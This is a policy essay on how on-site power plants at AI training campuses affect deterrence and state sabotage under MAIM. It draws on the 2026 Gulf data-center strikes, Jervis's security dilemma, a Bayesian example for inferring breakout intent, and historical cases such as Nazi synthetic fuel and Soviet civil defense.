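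The argument's weak point is its assumption that attacking the grid is a mild option. The Texas blackouts of February 2021 cut off more than four million homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. An attack on that scale would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US grid. If that threat is what deters attacks, attacking the grid was never a low-risk option for rivals. A state could attack only the lines or substation that serve one campus, but it could attack a private power plant just as narrowly.

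A single blackout does little to stop a training run, because training resumes from the last checkpoint. Three days without power would delay a 90-day run by about 3%. If on-site power keeps a rival from causing such a blackout, the rival loses little unless it could have caused them repeatedly.

The argument is more convincing for a campus with both a full-size plant and a full-size grid connection. Disabling any one power-related target in the table would not stop such a campus, so a state would have to disable both supplies at once or attack the buildings. A rival that expected a campus to gain a second supply, such as a grid connection in the spring, might also be tempted to act before then.

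### A smaller target than the public grid

The opposite argument is that a dedicated power plant gives a rival a better target than the grid does. Disabling it would stop the training without cutting off a hospital or leaving homes without heat. The victim would have less reason to retaliate on a large scale, so the threat of an attack would be more credible. That suits supporters of MAIM, who want states to have a series of limited steps they can take before resorting to war.

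The argument works best for a plant that serves only the data center. Meta's Ohio campus, designed never to join the regional grid, comes close. But the gas plant in Freestone County, Texas, must supply the grid in an emergency, so damaging it during a shortage would hurt the public too. A pipeline that feeds a campus may also supply towns and public power plants.

A less harmful attack may also be more tempting. A government that would never black out Ohio might be willing to damage one company's engines, and it might misjudge how the other side would respond. Workers at these plants could be killed, and an attack on American or Chinese soil would be a grave step whatever the target. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College similarly write, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that locating data centers inside large countries protects them from all but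 the most aggressive attacks.

The argument that on-site power is stabilizing is therefore strongest for a remote off-grid campus, and the argument that it is destabilizing is strongest for a campus with two full power supplies. A campus on bridge power can start as the first kind and become the second when it connects to the grid.

### When the plant is a reactor

Damage to a gas plant can cause a fire or an explosion, but damage to a reactor could spread radioactive material far beyond the campus. That risk weakens the claim that on-site power offers a rival a less harmful target.

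With today's large reactors, a state could cut the power without attacking the reactor, because most US reactors shut down when they lose the grid. This is still risky, since the plant must then cool its fuel on emergency power. Small reactors that can run without the grid would remove this option and leave the reactor itself as the main power-related target. A 75 MW reactor holds far less radioactive material than a 1,200 MW one, but a gigawatt campus would need about 14 of the smaller reactors.

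Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, even when the stations are military objectives, if the attacks could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends if the station gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop it. A government that saw a rival's AI project as a weapon might claim this exception. China is a party to the protocol, but the United States has never ratified it.

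A reactor can also create a deadline for an attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. The Israeli government said that bombing a running reactor would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad, and that no Israeli government could have ordered such an attack. A state that feared an AI campus with its own reactors might see the months before fuel loading as its last chance to attack.

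A rival state could still target the cooling equipment, switchgear and chip halls, and destroying them would stop the training without hitting the reactor. But a missile aimed at a building next to a reactor could miss and hit the reactor. The argument that on-site power is destabilizing is therefore stronger for a reactor than for a gas plant.

### The Gulf strikes

Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026 are the best available evidence of what happens when a state uses force against such sites. They began on March 1 with the drone strikes on AWS, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February. AWS blamed the damage in Bahrain on a drone strike close to its site, while Clancy and Naugle write that debris from a downed drone caused it.

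AWS at first blamed the fire in the UAE on falling "objects." On March 2 it attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. AWS also reported further damage from the water used to fight the fires. The outages affected businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National (2026). AWS had not restored full service in either country by May.

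Iran presented the data centers as deliberate targets. Fars, a state-controlled news agency, said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to identify the part such centers play in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute. It also threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate AI data center in the UAE, but Clancy and Naugle report that it did not do so.

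On-site generators would have done little for buildings that were on fire or badly damaged. AWS's usual safeguard against outages also fell short. The company divides each region into several groups of data centers with separate power, so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the drones hit two sites in the same region. The safeguard works well against accidents but not against an attacker who can choose several targets. Iran's retaliation also disrupted energy production in the Gulf, so an on-site gas plant might have had trouble getting fuel.

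The strikes have limited bearing on a contest between the United States and China. The sites were ordinary cloud data centers, not training campuses with their own power plants, and the attacks took place during an open war, in small countries within range of Iran's drones. They show that a state at war will attack commercial data centers and can disable them for months, but not whether China would attack a campus in Texas to stop a training run.

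Vogt and Kollars expect new campuses to be more attractive targets because they concentrate more value in one place. They describe a proposed 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9 GW power station. It would be nearly immune to a blackout, but its computers, power plant and the end of its pipeline would all be on the same piece of land.

### Would sabotage work at all?

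Several critics doubt that states could stop a rival's AI project by sabotage, or that anyone would believe the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, AI progress is gradual, so it has no obvious moment like a missile launch.

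Wildeford and Delaney's main worry about the credibility of sabotage threats is that the saboteur could itself be deterred. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also doubt that attacks would succeed, since a developer could rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere.

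*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes stopping a project from delaying it. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developer can return to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

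A delay may not be enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will. Abecassis argues that the state trying to stop the project would then have to also threaten targets unrelated to AI. This would replace deterrence by denial, which works by making the project fail, with deterrence by punishment, which is generally more dangerous. On-site power slightly increases the pressure to make this shift because it makes some kinds of disruption shorter or impossible.

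In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research institute, restates a criticism he published earlier with two colleagues. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, he argues, but its intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Jason Ross Arnold raises the same difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

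Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence because under MAIM a state threatens to disable a project before it finishes, which doesn't depend on retaliation or even on anyone knowing who carried out the attack. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They add that even an attack that fails to stop a project could slow it, force its owner to spend money on defense, and show how serious the attacker is.

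Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution is fair for covert sabotage but less convincing for missiles, whose origin is usually obvious. A government that expects retaliation may decide not to fire them. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, which could happen but is a prediction. The critics may overstate the number of targets. Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related sites, but only a few campuses can run the largest training jobs. A developer without a second suitable cluster could lose months to an attack like those in the Gulf.

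### If the critics are right

If sabotage would fail anyway, on-site power does little to reduce a rival's ability to stop a training run. A Chinese analyst who shared Mazarr's doubts would have no strong reason to be alarmed by a gas plant in Texas, since China couldn't have stopped the run even without the plant. The developer would also have less military reason to build the plant, which makes a commercial motive more likely.

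The two sides in this debate would judge on-site power differently. Mazarr wants states to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make attacks pointless through hardening, dispersal and spare capacity. He compares this to the Cold War, when both superpowers could survive a first strike and retaliate. He doesn't mention generators, but they would fit his program. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. For Hendrycks and Khoja, a state confirms its hostile intentions when it hardens its AI projects while refusing to be open about them or negotiate. They are writing about deliberate defense against sabotage, but a foreign government may struggle to distinguish that from a company installing generators to avoid waiting for its utility.

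The signaling problem would remain even if the critics were right, because governments act on what they believe. Leaders who think their saboteurs could stop a rival's training run will worry about anything that seems to make this harder, even if the saboteurs would have failed. They may also know that Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, threatens massive retaliation and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. Wildeford and Delaney call it risky and do not clearly recommend it, but a suspicious government could see a self-powered campus as the first step in that strategy.

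However, the likely response to a misreading would change. A government that fears a campus but has no workable way to stop it has less reason to strike and more reason to speed up its own AI program, perhaps with on-site generators.

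## How a rival would infer intent from a power supply

A foreign government can photograph the power plant beside a data center, but the photographs won't show why someone built it. The owner may have wanted to open sooner, guard against sabotage, or prepare for a breakout, and the same engines would serve any of these purposes.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, he wrote, but a state that protects itself often makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and stop their trade. When other states arm in response, everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted a fight.

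The security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking. Jervis argued that it almost disappears when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then protect itself without frightening anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intent by building things a peaceful state would not need.

Generators are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Nobody can attack a country with a gas turbine, but Jervis noted that protective equipment can also help an aggressor, as when a criminal wears a bulletproof vest. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once forts on the western border kept France out, the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies. Although defensive, the forts would leave Germany freer to threaten its other neighbors.

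On-site power resembles those forts because it protects whatever the chips are doing. If they are training a better customer service model, a rival loses nothing when the training survives a blackout. If they are close to producing the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the same generators help make it happen. How a rival views the power plant therefore depends mostly on what it thinks of the training run.

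This also makes an owner's innocence hard to prove. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely reveal their motives only when offense and defense look different and neither has a large advantage.

Jervis argued that states pay special attention to actions they believe a peaceful state would not take, so a new transport route alarms them more if it has no commercial value. In 1906 Britain rejected a Russian protest about British activities in part of Persia by replying that the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack India or make Britain fear an attack. A rival could judge a power plant the same way, by asking whether a company that only wanted to sell computing would have built it.

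### Signals and indices

Jervis had earlier divided the evidence that states use to judge one another into signals and indices, as Jack Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of his work. A signal is something a state says or does to communicate its intentions, and a dishonest state can often send it as easily as an honest one. An index is a fact or pattern of behavior that observers believe because it would be too hard to fake or is too deeply part of what the state is.

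A press release stating that some turbines will run only until the grid connection arrives is a signal. The gas contract, the number of engines and the size of the fuel tanks are closer to indices, since a site can't run for a month on fuel it doesn't have. But they show how long the site could run on its own power, and are much weaker evidence of intent.

A rival can't infer intent from a power plant's high cost alone. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), describes an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state can't recover or severely limits its later choices. A commercial developer may earn back the cost of a gas plant within months, so a company with purely commercial aims would willingly pay for one, and a rival learns almost nothing from the expense. A rival could learn more from fuel tanks that a commercial developer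 would never pay for, even if they cost a tenth as much.

Owners can also manage what outsiders see. A government planning a breakout could leave out the fuel tanks and copy an ordinary Texas campus, accepting less endurance to look harmless.

### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if another is. An analyst multiplies it by the odds that applied before the observation:

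new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts by believing that 1% of large AI campuses belong to breakout projects, which makes the odds 1 to 99. Suppose also that 30% of commercial campuses and 60% of breakout campuses have on-site power. These figures are illustrative, and those for breakout projects are guesses because nobody has observed an AI breakout. If a campus has on-site power, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 30, or 2. The odds that it belongs to a breakout project rise to 2 to 99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 2%.

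Suppose the campus also stores a month of fuel, as 1% of commercial campuses and 30% of breakout campuses do. The likelihood ratio for this observation is 30, so the two observations together multiply the odds by 60. The odds become 60 to 99, a probability of about 38%.

Out of 1,000 campuses, 10 would belong to breakout projects and 990 would be commercial. About 297 of the commercial campuses and six of the breakout campuses would have on-site power, so on-site power alone reveals little about intent. About three commercial campuses and two breakout campuses would have both on-site power and a month of fuel. A rival that attacked all five would hit more commercial campuses than breakout campuses and would miss eight of the ten breakout campuses.

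Some evidence supports the 30% figure for commercial sites. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* reported that Cleanview found 30% of planned US data center capacity would use power that developers build themselves, and Thomas later put the share above 25%. CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected on-site plants to supply a quarter to a third of the growth in data centers' electricity demand through 2030.

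These are shares of capacity, though, and self-powered campuses are unusually large, with Thomas's 59 sites averaging about 1.5 GW. The share of sites with their own power is therefore probably lower, which would make on-site power somewhat stronger evidence of intent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Probability after seeing on-site power | Probability after also seeing a month of fuel |
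|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0% | 38% |
| Analyst starts at 0.1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Analyst starts at 5% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 10% of commercial sites have on-site power | 5.7% | 65% |
| Every breakout site has on-site power | 3.3% | 50% |
| 5% of commercial sites store a month of fuel | 2.0% | 11% |
| 5% of breakout sites store a month of fuel, because the rest avoid attention | 2.0% | 9% |
| Only sites with on-site power store a month of fuel | 2.0% | 23% |

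On-site power is weak evidence in every row except those where the analyst was already suspicious. If 30% of commercial sites have it, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3, even if every breakout project has it. The result for stored fuel is much less stable because it depends heavily on how rare fuel tanks are at ordinary sites, and a few cautious companies could change that by buying some.

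The last row drops the independence assumption. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, within each group, a campus with its own plant is no more likely to store fuel than a campus without one. That is unrealistic, because a site without generators has little use for a month of fuel. If only self-powered sites store it, 1% of commercial campuses and 30% of breakout campuses have both a plant and stored fuel. The combined ratio is then 30 instead of 60, because every campus with fuel tanks also has generators.

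The same mistake gets worse as the list of clues grows. Backup engines, a second pipeline and a stock of spare parts may all follow from one decision to make an off-grid site reliable. An analyst who gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplies them gets 8, although the three together may be little more evidence than one.

A second simplification is that the example has only two explanations. An owner might also prepare a site for attack out of fear, without planning to dominate anybody. Suppose the analyst thinks 1% of campuses belong to breakout projects, 4% to frightened owners and 95% to ordinary businesses. If frightened owners build exactly as breakout projects do, an analyst who sees on-site power and a month of fuel should put the chance of a breakout project at 15%, a frightened owner at 61% and an ordinary business at 24%. The fuel may show that the owner expects trouble, but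 the analyst can't tell from it whether the owner is planning a breakout or is only afraid.

The commercial rate also changes quickly. Of the first 46 self-powered projects that Cleanview identified, developers announced 90% in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. An analyst still using a commercial rate of 3% would get a likelihood ratio of 20 and conclude from the same photograph that the chance of a breakout was 17%.

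### Which features commerce explains

The table below ranks features of a power supply by how well commercial reasons explain them, from best to worst. Nobody seems to have published such a ranking, so the order is a judgment based on costs and industry practice.

| Feature | Why a company might want it | What would weaken that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On-site turbines or engines | The campus can open years before a grid connection arrives | The utility had already offered full power on time |
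| Spare units | Machines break down and need servicing | Capacity far above 1.5 times the total peak load, with no permit limit to explain it |
| Duplicate gas routes | One pipeline failure would stop an off-grid campus | The campus already has a full-size grid connection |
| Stockpiled parts | Turbine cores and transformers have long waiting times | Several years' supply of major components |
| Refusal of an available grid connection | The owner avoids grid charges and orders to cut its load | The terms were good and the utility's service reliable |
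| Weeks of stored fuel | The pipeline is late, or gas runs short in winter | Permanent tanks beside a reliable pipeline |
| Military ownership of the plant | A base shares land and power with a private tenant | The plant serves only a training campus |
| A buried gas plant | Almost none | Little is left to weaken |

Lost revenue explains the first few rows. By Thomas's revenue estimate, a 1 GW campus loses about $30 million each day it is idle. At that rate, a second gas connection or a spare transformer could pay for itself in one long outage.

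Stored fuel is harder to justify in this way. A company would buy tanks big enough for a month of LNG only if it feared a very long gas failure, and a grid connection would usually be a cheaper way to protect against one.

Refusing a grid connection is poor preparation for a breakout, though it may look secretive. A planner who expected sabotage would accept the utility's offer and keep the generators as well. The likelihood ratio of a breakout project to an ordinary company, given a refusal, could therefore be close to 1 or even below it, although commercial motives explain a refusal less well than they explain spare engines. A feature should alarm a careful analyst only if a breakout project would want it and a company wouldn't.

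A buried gas plant meets both conditions. Gas engines and turbines need a lot of air and give off a lot of heat, so burying them adds expense and difficulty without providing any more computing. The rule doesn't apply to hydroelectric plants, which engineers often build inside mountains because the water falls there.

Military ownership is more ambiguous. It would show that a government cares about the plant, but armed forces also want reliable electricity for their bases. Jervis quoted the British foreign secretary Sir John Simon, who told doubters at the interwar disarmament talks that a blurred line still has clear ground on either side. Turbines and buried plants are clear cases, and most of the other features lie somewhere between them.

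### The same plant in Texas, China and the Gulf

All these judgments depend on what is normal where the campus is. Off-grid campuses are ordinary in Texas. The law firm Troutman (2026) focused its study of off-grid data centers on Texas because the state has a deregulated retail electricity market and a more advanced behind-the-meter market than most of the country. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) still lists grid connection among the causes of delay for American projects in November 2026. Even without a delay, a private plant can protect its owner from volatile prices and grid disturbances, according to S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026), though the owner takes on the risks of running it.

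The most advanced American developers use off-grid power too. OpenAI's Shackelford County campus is one case, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's main campus in Texas will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. A rival would watch these companies most closely, so it could easily notice their power plants and miss those that companies with much less advanced models are building.

China's data centers do not seem to face comparable grid delays. David Fishman, an analyst of the Chinese power sector, told Fortune (2025) that the country's reserve margin, its spare generating capacity above peak demand, has never fallen below 80–100%. US regional grids typically have about 15%. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. China's current five-year plan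 aims to add another 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030.

One example is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting, reports 89 running or planned data centers there and about 15 GW of committed computing capacity. The wider region has 117 GW of wind power and about 130 GW of fossil fuel plants. New data centers usually take 12–18 months to build in China, compared with 18–24 months in the United States.

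A national surplus doesn't guarantee power at a particular site. Caixin's *China's AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026) reports that experts at an industry forum in May 2026 said fast-growing data centers were creating new problems for grid planning and operations. They worried less about the total amount of electricity than about whether the grid could deliver it at the right moment and stay stable locally. Still, none of these accounts describes Chinese developers waiting years for power, as developers do in Virginia. An American analyst who saw an off-grid gas plant beside a Chinese data center would therefore have less reason to accept the innocent explanation that the developer was avoiding a long wait for the grid.

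China has a different reason for dedicated power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), its five-year plan for 2026–2030 promotes "green direct connection," which links computing sites to clean energy. The previous plan did not mention it. Világgazdaság reports that some projects can connect their own power plant directly to a data center, avoiding some of the national grid's limits and part of its transmission fees. A private line from a wind farm to a data center in Inner Mongolia therefore fits a published policy. On a calm night, the line would supply little power, so a training run would need another source.

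The significance of stored fuel depends on the type of fuel and the location. A coal plant burns roughly 7,000–10,000 tonnes a day for each gigawatt it produces and normally keeps weeks of coal in its yard, so a month of fuel beside a Chinese data center could be an ordinary coal pile. The same supply of LNG beside a Texas data center would need explaining.

Both governments could misjudge each other by assuming that on-site power is as common in the other country as in their own. Suppose only 5% of commercial campuses in China have their own full-size plants. A Chinese analyst who applied that rate to Texas would give on-site power a likelihood ratio of 12 instead of 2 and put the chance of a breakout at 11%. An American analyst who applied the Texas rate to China would make the opposite mistake and give on-site power too little weight.

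The Gulf differs from both. After the drone strikes of March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a target list of dozens of facilities belonging to American technology companies, according to Balents (2026). A Gulf government that expects more missiles has good reason to want spare generators, stored fuel and water, and reinforced buildings, even for a data center that holds bank records. If 40% of ordinary Gulf sites and 60% of breakout sites stored a month of fuel, finding that much fuel at a site would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of breakout.

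Jervis described a similar difference between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait to see what other states intended, while Austria had strong neighbors on every side and could not. An Austrian precaution might have looked aggressive if Britain had taken it.

| What an analyst sees | Texas | Inner Mongolia | A Gulf state within missile range |
|---|---|---|---|
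| Off-grid gas plant | common | unusual, since the grid has surplus power | plausible, since gas supplies much of the region's power |
| Weeks of fuel on site | unusual at a gas plant | normal at a coal plant | sensible precaution |
| Private line to a wind or solar farm | a way to get power sooner | national policy | a way to save gas |
| Reinforced power plant | hard to explain | hard to explain | likely after the 2026 strikes |

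A campus in the Gulf may also serve the intentions of both the host government and an American company that trains its models there under the host's protection. The walls and fuel tanks could reflect the host's fear of Iran, while China's analysts might care only about the American model inside.

### When a low likelihood ratio doesn't reassure

A government doesn't have to believe that a breakout is likely before it acts. Suppose that acting against a campus costs C, including the risk of retaliation, that a successful breakout by the rival would cost L, and that the action would work with probability s. If the government compares only these costs, it will act when

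p > C ÷ (s × L)

where p is the probability that the campus belongs to a breakout project. If L is 20 times C and the action is sure to work, the threshold is 5%. On-site power alone, at 2%, would not reach it, but on-site power with a month of fuel would. If L is 100 times C, the threshold falls to 1%, and the government in the example was ready to act before it saw any generators. Doubts about sabotage push the other way. An action that works one time in five raises a 5% threshold to 25%.

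Worst-case analysis in effect makes L enormous, so almost any probability is too high. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Both proposals came from a fear that it would soon be too late to act.

Worst-case thinking can also lead planners to overlook the peaceful outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the author never considered the possibility of neither country building one.

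Secrecy makes such thinking easier. In the worked example, an analyst who can see that a self-powered campus has no large fuel store may lower the estimate from 2% to 1.4%. An analyst who can't tell should stay at 2%, but one who assumes the campus must be hiding a month of fuel will raise it to 38%. Secrecy is weak evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their equipment and contracts private.

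Leaders may not reason this way. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American leaders under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's. She found that leaders relied on their expectations and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly actions. Intelligence agencies concentrated on what they knew best, the adversary's weapons and equipment.

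If the pattern holds for AI, intelligence agencies will judge intent by counting generators and fuel tanks, while their leaders will rely on what a rival president or technology executive told them in person. Yarhi-Milo also expects leaders who already distrust an adversary to dismiss its reassuring actions, for example as the product of economic interests. Such a leader could treat a company's decision to build generators as strategic but dismiss their removal as cost-cutting.

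Official language can do more than any piece of equipment to raise a rival's starting estimate of military intent. The US government presents its AI plan as a strategy for "AI dominance" and calls for technical standards for high-security data centers that can withstand attacks, according to S&P Global. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington research organization, calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa describes the grid as the "strategic chokepoint" in the AI race. He counts on-site generation among the technologies that can make the grid easier to defend and argues that power sources needing little or no refueling would hold up better in a blockade. He is mostly concerned with protecting the public's electricity, but a Chinese analyst looking for a military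 purpose behind American generators could quote him.

Americans who comment on China's power supply also describe a race. OpenAI has warned Washington that an "electron gap" with China threatens America's lead in AI, The Straits Times reports. A report by the data company Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, linked Chinese data centers to military ambitions. Strider's chief executive, Greg Levesque, said the Chinese "view this as an existential race," according to George Washington University. These commentators were discussing China's total supply and its data centers in general, and did not accuse any particular campus of preparing to keep running during an attack.

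Chinese state media have so far treated America's electricity supply as a weakness. Li (2026), in the Global Times article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, called electricity Washington's "shortest stave," the one that limits how much a barrel can hold. The article contrasts American computing sites that secure their own generation with China's unified grid. A November column in the state magazine Beijing Review, *The Race to Power AI* (2026), asks which country's energy strategy will prove more effective.

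Neither government appears to have publicly described the other's on-site data center power as preparation for a breakout. The Chinese articles fit the commercial explanation that American companies build power plants because the grid is slow to supply them. But state media articles are weak evidence of what the government believes, and China's military analysts may have a different view. If Washington's talk of dominance raised their starting estimate that the United States is preparing for a breakout from 1% to 5%, the same gas plant in Texas would raise it to almost 10%, and a month of stored fuel would raise it to 76%.

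## How earlier preparations for energy self-sufficiency were read

History is a rough check on the probabilities guessed in the worked example above. Other governments have had to work out why Germany in the 1930s, the Soviet Union in the 1970s and China over the past two decades prepared to withstand a blockade or an attack, and why the United States is now doing so at its military bases.

### Germany's fuel from coal

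Germany had plenty of coal and little oil, but its chemists had found two ways to make liquid fuel from coal. Hydrogenation forces hydrogen into coal under high pressure. The Fischer-Tropsch process, which turns the coal into gas first, made good diesel but poor gasoline, according to ETHW's *Synthetic Fuels*, an engineering history. The chemical company I. G. Farben was already making gasoline by hydrogenation at a loss. In December 1933 the new Nazi government guaranteed it a price that covered its costs and a profit.

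German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky* explains that a confidential memorandum Hitler wrote in August 1936 became the basis of the Four Year Plan. In it he wrote that the army and the economy must be ready for war within four years and that the expansion of motor fuel production must be complete within 18 months, according to Nuremberg trial records in the Mazal Library. According to Yad Vashem's *Four-Year Plan*, he wanted an economy strong enough to endure a blockade.

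Only a few senior Nazis received the memorandum, but Hitler announced the plan itself at the party rally that September, the History Learning Site reports. The public version could be explained peacefully, because Germany was short of foreign currency and making fuel at home reduced its import bill. But other facts pointed to war. Germany had restored conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had said publicly that the country could do without butter but not without guns.

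Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small office, studied how ready foreign industries were for war. By the later 1930s it was reporting that Germany was organizing its economy for war. British planners also concluded that Germany lacked the oil and metals for a long war, so a blockade would wear it down. This was a reasonable conclusion, since Germany still imported about 70% of its oil in 1938, but the planners did not foresee how much Germany would gain from conquest and from its 1939 trade deal with the Soviet Union.

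The memorandum became public only after the war, and its deadline showed that self-sufficiency was part of a plan for war. The American judges who tried I. G. Farben's managers still acquitted all of them of planning aggressive war, though they convicted some of plunder and of using slave labor. The judges did not accept that someone who expanded a fuel plant must have known what Hitler intended.

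Cost was the most informative detail available at the time. Gasoline made from coal cost several times as much as imported gasoline, so no company would have expanded production on that scale without the state's guarantee. The Mazal Library records include a similar argument that planned synthetic rubber output far exceeded peacetime needs and that only military considerations could explain the expense.

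Germany's willingness to pay the high cost of synthetic fuel showed only that it expected someone to cut off its supplies. The Allied blockade of the First World War had caused severe hunger, so a purely defensive German government might also have paid for synthetic fuel. Hitler's government differed in having a secret deadline for being ready for war and in demanding other countries' territory, which it soon did publicly.

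Coal production was a weaker clue to Germany's war preparations than some analysts suggest. Gabriel Collins, an energy researcher at Rice University, told a congressional commission that Germany's coal output nearly doubled between 1933 and 1939 while American output lagged well behind. His *Energy Stockpiling as A China Strategic Warning Indicator* (2024) treats this as a sign that Germany was on a war footing years before its first troop movements. But 1933 was near the bottom of the Depression, and Germany regained the Saar coalfield in 1935, so much of the increase would have happened under a peaceful government.

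### The dispute over Soviet shelters

In the 1970s, American experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. The Soviet government had a large civil defense program under military control, with more than 100,000 full-time staff, and had been building shelters faster since the late 1960s. A 1976 congressional hearing discussed rumors of a "civil defense gap" and a complete split in expert opinion, according to its transcript.

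The alarming interpretation came partly from Team B, a panel of outside experts that the CIA's director allowed to challenge the official estimates. In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B argued that Soviet leaders seemed to have concluded they could fight and win a nuclear war. It cited civil defense as part of the evidence and warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. The report acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately chosen members with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence community's.

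Team B argued that the official analysts relied too much on what satellites and other technical means could measure and too little on Soviet military doctrine. It also argued that they judged each program separately and so missed the combined effect of shelters, hardened command posts and new missiles.

Others worried that the Soviet Union could use its shelters for intimidation. At a November 1976 hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production (*Defense Industrial Base*, 1977), Senator John Tower said he worried that Moscow might gain diplomatic leverage from being better able to survive a nuclear exchange. He also quoted a Congressional Research Service study that called talk of Soviet survival premature but added that the balance was starting to shift.

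In 1977, State Department officials tried to stop the CIA from releasing an unclassified paper on Soviet civil defense, according to the agency's *Release of 'The Soviet Civil Defense Program' as Unclassified* (1977). The CIA published its assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, in July 1978. The agency agreed with Team B that Soviet planners saw civil defense as part of fighting a war, but disagreed about how well the program would work and how much confidence it gave Soviet leaders.

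| What a plan to survive nuclear war would need | What the CIA found |
|---|---|
| Shelter for leaders | Probably enough for virtually all of about 110,000 officials, though a direct attack could destroy every fixed shelter it had identified |
| Shelter for essential workers | Space for 12–24% of the workforce at key plants |
| Shelter for city residents | Space for 10–20% of people in larger cities |
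| Practiced evacuation | No evidence of exercises that moved people out of a large city |
| Dispersed industry | New plants often stood next to old ones, and new tanks filled the open spaces at fuel storage sites |
| Hardened industry | Little evidence of it |

The CIA estimated that staff pay, specialized military units and shelter construction for Soviet civil defense together cost less than 1% of the country's defense budget. It simulated an American retaliatory strike on military and economic targets and found that Soviet casualties would exceed 100 million with only a few hours' warning. A week of preparation could reduce them to the low tens of millions, but industry would still suffer massive damage. The agency did not believe that the civil defense program would make Moscow more willing to risk a nuclear attack. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes a study by the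 US arms control agency that December, which also found that civil defense could do little.

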